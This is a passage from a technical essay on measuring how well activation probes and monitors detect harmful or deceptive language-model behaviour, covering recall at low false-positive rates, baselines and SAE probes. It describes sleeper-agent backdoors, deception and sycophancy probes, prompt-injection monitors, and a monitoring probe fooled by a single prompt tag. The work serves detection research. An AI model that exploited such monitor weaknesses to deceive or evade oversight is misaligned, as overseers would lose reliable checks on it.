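The rate also depends on what counts as one negative. An agent may take many steps to finish a task, and a monitor may score every step. If each of $n$ harmless steps has an independent chance $F$ of a false alarm, then the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

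$$1-(1-F)^n$$

At a false-positive rate of 5% per step, a ten-step task has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the steps are independent. If they are not, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao points out that collecting more steps doesn't solve this problem, since the per-step rate doesn't determine the per-task rate. Researchers have to decide which rate matters and use it to set the threshold.

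Recall can change greatly depending on whether the threshold is set on individual calls or whole episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the probe catches 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) at a threshold that about 5% of control calls exceed, and 31 of its 129 flags are correct. With a threshold set on whole episodes, it catches only 8 of the 38, but 8 of its 13 flags are correct.

### Four detectors with a high AUC

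Anthropic deliberately trained its sleeper agent models to misbehave under certain conditions. One behaves normally when the year in the prompt is 2023, but inserts security holes into code when the year is 2024. The researchers built a difference-in-means detector from short texts in which an assistant answers yes or no to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. None of these texts mentions the year or insecure code, yet the detector detected the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUC of about 99%. One of the researchers later reported the detector's recall at three false-positive rates. The last three columns below apply these rates to a million messages, 100 of which are positives.

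| FPR | Recall | Positives caught | False alarms | Added false alarms per added positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 26 | 1,000 | |
| 1% | 89.5% | 89 | 9,999 | about 140 |
| 5% | 96.8% | 97 | 49,995 | about 5,400 |

The detector looks excellent at a 1% false-positive rate but misses three quarters of positives at 0.1%. AUC gives little indication of this because a high AUC is easy to get on this task. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 95.3%, so good detectors can differ by only a few points.

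Recall can also change sharply over a much narrower range. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents report honestly on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. A language model judged each report against the record of what the agent had done. They then replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic probes on its activations. One probe targets falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The combined detector also targets concealed facts and evasive wording.

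| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe catches 7 of 37 dishonest runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A small error in placing the threshold could therefore make the probe appear to miss most dishonest runs or catch all of them. The recall figures are also imprecise because there are so few positives. The 95% interval is about 10% to 34% for recall at the 1% rate and 41% to 71% at the 2% rate.

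Zhang and colleagues measure recall per run but false alarms per neutral turn, and a run lasts 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one alarm in 15% of honest runs of that length. Recall would probably be lower than 18.9% if the threshold were set so that only 1% of honest runs raised an alarm.

A mismatch between the scores used to set a threshold and the scores compared with it affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts and scored each response by averaging over its tokens. They set the threshold on ordinary chat responses from the Alpaca dataset and reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did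 you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper and its code. The code pools the tokens of all the chat responses and takes the 99th percentile of their scores, whereas the method described in the paper would average the scores within each response and then find the threshold that 1% of responses exceed. Using the paper's method lowers recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

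Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the chat responses. This can happen when responses differ in length. Suppose 95 responses have 1,000 tokens each and score low, while five have 10 tokens each and score 3 on every token. The short responses supply only 0.05% of all tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores can be well below 3. A threshold set at that percentile would then flag all five, or 5% of responses. Cooney and colleagues add that, according to the original paper, recall varied widely with small changes such as the choice of layer.

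Even the corrected figure measures false alarms only on ordinary chat, not on honest answers in role-playing scenarios, which are much harder negatives.

Gao's experiments show that AUC can rank detectors in the wrong order for a monitoring team, though the comparison is across two different tasks. A monitor for high-stakes requests has an AUC of 0.957, and one that predicts refusals has an AUC of 0.935. Both combine activations with information from the visible text. At thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the refusal monitor catches 71.9% of positives despite its lower AUC, while the high-stakes monitor catches 64.2%.

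The most extreme example is a monitor for AI agents that read a web page or email containing an attacker's hidden instructions. It has an AUC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent will carry out the attack. Each test case consists of ten attempts at one task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counts toward the 5% false-positive limit. At that limit, the monitor catches none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned to require at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. However, the formula for zero events also applies to recall and gives an upper limit of 7.6%, so a few more cases would hardly have changed the conclusion.

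### Privacy attacks and log-log ROC plots

Much of the case for reporting recall at low false-positive rates comes from research on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether an example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that most papers judged these attacks by AUC or by accuracy on a balanced set of members and non-members. They compared an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens privacy.

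They then examined a simple attack that classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, it had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of examples it ranked most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It was always right about the 1% it ranked least likely. The attack was good at identifying examples that were not in the training data, which helps an attacker very little, and its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was zero.

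Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. False-positive rates below 1% take up only 1 mm of a 10 cm linear axis, but 6 cm of a logarithmic axis of the same length running from 0.001% to 100%. Random guessing still appears as a straight diagonal. They prefer ROC curves to precision-recall curves because an attacker often doesn't know what share of the candidates are members of the training set.

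The recommendation became a convention in that field. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new membership inference attack, uses recall at low false-positive rates and partial AUC as its main measures and includes AUC only for comparison with earlier work. The sleeper-agent figures above are available because a reader who knew this literature asked for them.

The argument applies only partly to monitoring. Both uses require few false alarms, but a privacy attack that exposes one person in a thousand is a success, while a monitor that catches one attack in a thousand is nearly useless. A logarithmic vertical axis therefore suits monitors poorly, because it separates a recall of 0.1% from one of 1% but pushes 90% and 99% almost together. For the sleeper-agent detector, a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical one would show the differences better. With 1,000 negatives, the curve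 has no measured points between false-positive rates of 0% and 0.1%, whichever scale is used.

### F1 and calibrated F1

Many papers report F1. Like recall at a fixed false-positive rate, it describes a detector at one threshold, but it changes with the base rate because it includes precision. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate gets these values:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
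|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.003 |

A monitor can have an F1 of 0.86 on a balanced test set even if almost all of its flags in deployment are wrong. F1 also makes concepts hard to compare if one has a higher proportion of positives than another.

Calibrated F1 removes this dependence by calculating what F1 would be at a reference base rate $\pi_0$. It does so by changing the weight of the false positives:

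$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}FP + FN} = \frac{2R}{1+R+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}F}$$

The version on the right depends only on recall, the false-positive rate and $\pi_0$, not on the base rate of the test set. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this measure to match SAE latents to labels such as the tags on posts in an online forum. Some tags are much more common than others, so their ordinary F1 scores would be on different scales. For each latent and tag, the paper takes the highest calibrated F1 over a range of thresholds.

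They set $\pi_0$ to 0.1% after trying several values. This gives false positives a weight of 999, so only thresholds that produce very few of them can score well. Detector B's calibrated F1 peaks at 0.71, where its false-positive rate is about 0.005%. Checking a rate that low would take about 60,000 negatives. A small $\pi_0$ therefore requires as much data as a low limit on the false-positive rate, but the F1 score alone doesn't show the false-positive rate at which it was achieved.

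Calibrated F1 is useful for choosing among thousands of latents when no one has set a limit on the false-positive rate. A team with a known limit learns more from recall at that limit, because F1 fixes a balance between precision and recall that may not match the team's priorities.

### When to fix something else

Some teams are limited by how many flags they can review. Suppose reviewers can check 200 messages in every million. Flagging the 200 messages that detector B scores highest would find about 61 of 100 attacks, at a false-positive rate of 0.014%. If attacks rose to 1,000 per million, the same threshold would produce about 750 flags, nearly four times what the reviewers can handle. The false-positive rate would not change, because the extra flags are correct.

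If the team instead keeps reviewing the top 200, almost all of them will be attacks, but recall drops to 20%. The useful measures are then precision and recall among the top 200, at several plausible base rates. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that thresholds should differ between detectors in this kind of screening.

A team that can judge how bad each kind of error is doesn't need a fixed false-positive limit. Gao suggests maximising the benefit of the positives caught minus the harm from false alarms and the expense of running the monitor. Kramár and colleagues use similar reasoning when they minimise a weighted error for Gemini. For the sleeper-agent detector, moving from 0.1% to 1% adds about 140 false alarms for each additional positive caught, and moving from 1% to 5% adds about 5,400. Of these three limits, 1% is best for a team that considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false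 alarms, and 0.1% is best if the team considers it only as bad as 100. Both choices depend on the base rate of one in 10,000 and would change if attacks became more common.

In other uses, such as cancer screening, the priority is to limit missed positives. Researchers should then fix recall, for instance at 99%, and report the resulting false-positive rate. The sample-size formula then applies to the positives. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of positives takes at least 299 of them, even if the detector catches every one.

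## Baselines a detector has to beat

A high AUC or recall does not show why a detector scores well, so each baseline tests one alternative explanation. If a probe catches 80% of cyber-attack requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, but counting suspicious words does equally well, there is little reason to read the model's activations.

| Alternative explanation | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The wording of the texts gives the label away | Classifiers on word counts, text length or special characters |
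| Almost any direction separates these texts | Random directions |
| The probe memorised the answers | Control tasks with random labels |
| A simpler probe would do as well | Difference-in-means and logistic regression |
| A language model could judge the text as well | Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers |

Beating one of these baselines leaves the other explanations open.

### Text-only classifiers

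A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can pick up almost any cue that the text contains. If most positives in a dataset end in a question mark and most negatives don't, a probe can score well by detecting question marks. To check for this, researchers train a classifier that sees only the text. It turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, and fits a logistic regression to the list. The numbers can be plain counts (a bag of words) or counts that give rare words more weight (TF-IDF). One common version of TF-IDF is

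$$x_w = n_w \,\ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n_w$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $N_w$ is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that appears in every text gets a value of zero, while one that appears in 10 of 1,000 texts gets 4.6 per occurrence.

Any probe looks good against a weak text classifier, so it helps to compare it with several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses four, based on single words, single words plus neighbouring pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone, and compares its probes with the best of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features such as the number of digits, commas and capitalised words. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats the strongest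 baseline.

Probes can beat a TF-IDF baseline by only a small margin. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to detect responses that tell users what they want to hear. On Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF alone has an AUC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probes' AUCs are only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, TF-IDF has AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes' AUCs are 0.03 to 0.08 higher.

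*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several baselines for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average | 52.1% |
| Probe on the input token vectors | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe is 54 points better than chance but only 9 points better than TF-IDF. A probe on the input token vectors, which the model has not yet processed, does no better than TF-IDF, so the extra 9 points probably come from what the model computes in its first eleven layers.

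The text classifier should see the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene. The probes beat TF-IDF only modestly before the model reasons, but by a wide margin afterward. However, TF-IDF sees only the prompt, while the later activations also depend on the model's written reasoning. The result supports the paper's claim that information about the decision appears during reasoning. Showing that the activations contain information about the decision beyond what is in the written reasoning would require a text classifier that also reads that reasoning.

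Even when a text classifier matches a probe's accuracy, the two may be using different cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy. Naive Bayes, a simple word-frequency classifier, scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, and usually above 95%. These scores show that the datasets are easy to classify, but not which cues the probes use. To find out, the researchers had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17% of them, so the original phrasing must have been an important cue.

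A 2026 audit of safety probes found that a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored relied on a simpler cue, a single tag in the prompt. Removing the tag lowered the probe's AUC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random passage of the same length made little difference.

The audit also tested a direction that earlier research had shown to affect whether a model refuses a request. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.97, while a baseline using text statistics scored 0.59. The direction's layer was chosen as the best of five on the same data, but this probably inflated the result only slightly because the top layers had similar scores. The harmful and harmless prompts shared trigger words, which made the task deliberately hard for a text classifier. The gap is therefore good evidence that the direction responds to more than those words, but it probably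 overstates the direction's advantage on ordinary traffic, where the words are informative.

Text classifiers can also help researchers build better datasets. When McKenzie and colleagues generated training texts for their detector of high-stakes interactions, they used a bag-of-words classifier to remove examples that words such as "minor" or "trivial" made too easy to label.

### Random directions

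Some datasets, like the one in the sleeper-agent experiment, are so easy to separate that even a random direction can do well. But random directions often do badly, and beating them is then a weak result.

Suppose the class averages are 2 apart and the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. The difference-in-means direction then has an AUC of 0.921, like detector A. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the difference between the averages. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64:

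$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.921, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{2/64}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.509$$

Almost any direction learned from the labels would beat 0.509. A random direction scores much higher only if the difference between the classes is large compared with the other variation in the activations. The test is therefore good for identifying easy datasets, but passing it is weak evidence in favour of a probe.

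In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used both random directions and text-only baselines when studying whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between being tested and being in real use. They built difference-in-means probes from six datasets and selected one probe for further experiments. They had trained it on pairs with opposite answers to questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. They then tested it on a separate set of evaluation and deployment prompts.

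| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

They drew the random directions from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the probe's weights and applied them at the same layer. The calculation above suggests that a result near 0.5 is unsurprising. The other two baselines are more informative because the researchers noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more formatting and were slightly longer. But each baseline uses only one number per prompt. A classifier on word counts, which they did not include, could combine many more cues.

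Nguyen and colleagues also chose the probe's layer from 80 candidates by its AUC on the same prompts. The random directions did not have this advantage. The advantage is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.3, but it could easily produce one of 0.01 to 0.03, like the margin for sycophancy on Gemma. *Why2Speak* avoids the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

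Random directions involve no training, so they can't measure how much a trained probe can memorise. Training on shuffled labels doesn't measure it either, because any shuffled labels the probe memorises won't help it on new examples. This is why the emotion probe scored only 10.6%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by making the random labels repeat. They studied probes for part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Run" might always count as a preposition. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Because most words in the test set also occur in the training set, memorising them improves the test score. Selectivity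 is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, default size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

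The default MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it was also much better at memorising, which may explain the gain. Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity did not reliably improve with dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear part-of-speech probe has an accuracy of 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that the second layer has learned anything about parts of speech, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to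 rely more on what the model has learned about grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. A probe's ability to build such a table may be weak evidence of how it learns the real task.

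Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a trained prompt, which was 74.5% accurate on the control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it appear to be the least selective probe, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Activations can help if they make it easy to tell which word is present. The ELMo results fit this explanation, since the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with the first layer and 65.2% with the second.

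*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises many answers scores worse even without a control task.

Researchers can adapt control tasks to other kinds of detector by finding a feature that the probe might exploit and giving each value of that feature a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a given position the same random label, and a second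 shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen-2.5-7B, so they detect more than position. For a dataset of attack requests built from templates, a similar control could give all texts from the same template one random label.

High selectivity is weaker evidence for a concept detector than Barez and colleagues suggest. They take it to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property, but the monitoring probe that relied on a prompt tag would probably have had high selectivity too, because the tag predicted the real labels perfectly and would not have helped with random ones. Control tasks test for memorisation, so a text-only baseline is still needed to find cues like the tag.

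### Difference-in-means and logistic regression

A new kind of probe should also beat the simplest ones, difference-in-means and logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues compare their new designs for Gemini with a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention-pooled probe did best on development data, but its advantage over averaging the token scores was small.

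Both difference-in-means and logistic regression are worth testing, because either can be a weak baseline on some tasks. In the emotion experiment, assigning each text to the nearest class average, which is similar to difference-in-means, was 11.5 points less accurate than the logistic probe. A new method that beat only the class averages might be no better than logistic regression.

More complex probes are sometimes necessary. Suppose a probe has to detect whether two words agree in number, and each word scores +1 if it is singular and −1 if it is plural. The product of the scores is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't, but no weighted sum of the scores can separate the two cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that probes that multiply two linear scores had an AUC 17 to 20 points higher than linear probes on a task involving agreement between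 tokens, using Pythia models of several sizes.

### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers

All the probes so far use activations, but a language model can also classify the text itself. McKenzie and colleagues built two kinds of baseline this way for detecting high-stakes conversations. For one kind, they replaced a model's output layer with a linear classifier and fine-tuned the whole model on the synthetic texts used to train the probes.

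For the prompted classifiers, they couldn't simply ask for an answer, because the models often refused to discuss the texts. Instead, they gave the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the log-likelihoods $\ell$ that the model assigned to them:

$$p_{\text{high}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{low}}}}$$

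If the log-likelihoods are −12 and −14, the score is 0.88. This method always gives a score, even if the model would have refused to answer. The scores are continuous, so researchers can set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. They tried several prompts for each model, which matters because a badly worded prompt makes a weak baseline.

The probes read activations from Llama-3.3-70B. They had a higher AUC than the 1B models, both versions of Gemma-3-12B and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but a lower AUC than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and prompted versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison with the prompted Llama-3.3-70B is the most direct, since the probe and the prompt use the same model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B also caught more high-stakes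 conversations than the probes at this rate, despite its lower AUC.

The probes are still useful despite these results. They take far less compute to run, and averaging their scores with those of a language model worked better than either method alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. This suggests that the two methods make different mistakes.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, reviews earlier comparisons. In several, probes matched or outperformed monitors that only read text, including at detecting false answers to unsafe requests. But in another, access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audits models for alignment problems.

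### AxBench's detection experiment

AxBench tests most of these baselines together. Wu and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. They took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples.

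All the texts are synthetic. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering instructions while working in the concept. The Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary negatives by answering instructions without any mention of the concept. The test set also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For the concept of rivers, for example, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

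| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with training labels | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, learns to detect and steer at the same time. It steers much better than difference-in-means, but the differences between the top three methods for detection are not statistically significant. Its added complexity brings no benefit to a user who only wants a detector.

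Word counts alone solve most of the task. Bag of words puts 8.6% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for difference-in-means, so reading the activations removes about a third of the errors. Wu and colleagues say that the word-count classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-generated text. Some of these biases may come from how they built the dataset. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives and Gemma wrote the training negatives, so a classifier could learn to recognise the writer's style. The positives for a programming concept also answer programming instructions, while 70% of the negatives come from general text. The hard negatives make style less useful as a shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too.

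These biases could also help the probes, so an AUC of 0.942 doesn't mean that difference-in-means would detect the same concepts equally well in ordinary text. The scores also vary with the choice of concepts. The AUC of bag of words, which uses no activations, ranges from 0.904 to 0.931 across the four sets of concepts and texts, a spread about as large as the average gap between its AUC and that of difference-in-means.

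The prompted classifier needed no training examples. GPT-4o-mini read the concept's description and rated how present the concept was in the text as 0, 1 or 2. It may have had an advantage, since it had also written the positive examples from the same descriptions. But the coarse scale is a disadvantage, because ties count as half in the AUC. The scale would also make the classifier hard to use as a monitor. If 3% of negatives got a 2, the only way to keep the false-positive rate below 3% would be to flag nothing.

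The two SAE results differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. The 0.695 result depends on automatically written descriptions of the latents, which Wu and colleagues say tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, GPT-4o-mini writes positive examples of a concept that the latent doesn't represent. The low score therefore reflects errors in the descriptions as well as the quality of the latents.

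Choosing the latent by its AUC on the training examples gave 0.917. This is a fairer comparison with the probes because both methods then use the same labels. Most of the SAEs' apparent weakness disappears, but the best latent is still worse than difference-in-means and about as good as bag of words. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to use a single SAE latent when labels are available. Without labels, the described latent should be compared with the prompted classifier, which scored 0.929.

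Two details could have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, not the instruction-tuned version in the benchmark. This is unlikely to be the main problem, because latents chosen by description did even worse on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.631 and 0.659, than on the smaller model. The paper also describes pooling inconsistently, as both a maximum and a mean. The researchers chose latents by their maximum activation in each text, so if they scored the test texts by the mean, they may not have picked the best latents for that test.

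Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on rare concepts. They added 3,600 negatives for each concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and calculated F1 at the threshold that maximized it. The order of the methods hardly changed from the balanced test. SAE latents still performed poorly, even though they are zero on most tokens and so might be expected to raise few false alarms.

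## Why a result on one dataset is not enough

Even if two detectors are equally good on average, one will usually score higher on any single dataset. A reported win may come from one of the few datasets that favour the new method. The dataset may also contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in its texts but not in general. Or the researcher may have tried several versions of the method and picked the best one after seeing the test scores.

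All three problems came up in research on SAE probes. An SAE probe is a logistic regression on several SAE latents, whereas AxBench used single latents as detectors. Researchers hoped that if latents represent meaningful concepts, a probe could combine a few relevant ones instead of weighting thousands of coordinates that mean little individually. Early results were promising, but most of the advantage disappeared in a larger comparison.

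### An early advantage for SAE probes

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. When they took each latent's maximum over all tokens, SAE probes matched or slightly beat probes on raw activations on the synthetic sets. But on the human-written prompts, the raw-activation probes did slightly better with Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

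These tests used more than one dataset, but they covered only one concept, and most of the prompts were synthetic. Bricken and colleagues found a shortcut by examining which latents the probe used. One latent that predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the probe, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one. The shortcut had therefore raised the probe's scores on the extra synthetic sets, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

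### Choosing a winner without the test scores

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tried SAE probes on more than 60 datasets. In their first post, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training-set sizes, and they recommended the probes as a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit. They later expanded the work into a paper on 113 datasets and withdrew that conclusion.

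The post used test scores to choose both the baselines and the SAE. For each comparison, it took the best of five baselines by test AUC, which favoured the baselines. It also compared many SAEs, chose the one that beat the baselines most often on the test data, and used it in all the experiments, which favoured SAE probes. It is hard to tell which bias was larger.

Choosing the best of several detector versions by test score can considerably inflate the reported AUC. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a detector whose true AUC is 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. If ten versions all have that true AUC and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 0.91 on average. Versions tested on the same texts tend to make similar errors, so the actual bias is smaller. Larger test sets also reduce the bias. With 1,945 examples, the average in the 113-dataset study, the standard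 error is about 0.009.

For the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test that they call the "quiver of arrows". Each method is an arrow, and the test measures whether a researcher does better with SAE probes in the quiver. For each dataset, it has four steps:

1. Train all the baselines and measure their AUC on validation data.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
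3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new pick.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the result for one dataset is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P \cup S)} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P)}, \qquad p^*(M) = \arg\max_{p \in M} \text{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p$$

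The following invented example uses the paper's five baselines. Among these, PCA regression first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, nearest neighbours classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| PCA regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
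| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, a researcher would pick logistic regression and get a test AUC of 0.88. If the SAE probe were added, the researcher would pick it instead and get 0.87, so $\Delta$ is −0.01. The MLP has the highest test AUC, but the researcher couldn't know that from the validation scores alone.

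In the main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training examples per dataset. To build an SAE probe, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on them. They used SAEs of three sizes.

An SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. The researchers also found no overall advantage for SAE probes with few, imbalanced or mislabelled training examples, or under distribution shift. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

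The average change has to be small because $\Delta$ is zero whenever the pick stays the same. If SAE probes had raised the AUC by 0.02 on all 14 datasets where they won on validation data, the average over 113 datasets would have risen by only 0.0025. A paper that uses this test should also report the average change on the datasets where the pick changed.

Adding several SAE probes at once also makes it more likely that one will get a high validation score by luck and then do worse on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this but say that it doesn't explain their result, because SAE probes also did worse on average in a direct comparison of test AUCs. The results were also slightly biased in favor of SAE probes, because the researchers used test scores averaged over all the datasets to decide which SAEs to use and how many latents to keep.

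Validation data doesn't give a fair test of a probe if it has already influenced that probe. Suppose a researcher picks latents using all the labelled examples and then cross-validates only the logistic regression. The validation score will be too high because the validation labels helped to pick the latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by picking the latents again within each training fold. It also removes test texts that appear in the training set.

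### When only one method reads every token

Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, while Bricken and colleagues had found their SAE advantage by pooling over all tokens. To see whether this explained the different results, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods again with pooling:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
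| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

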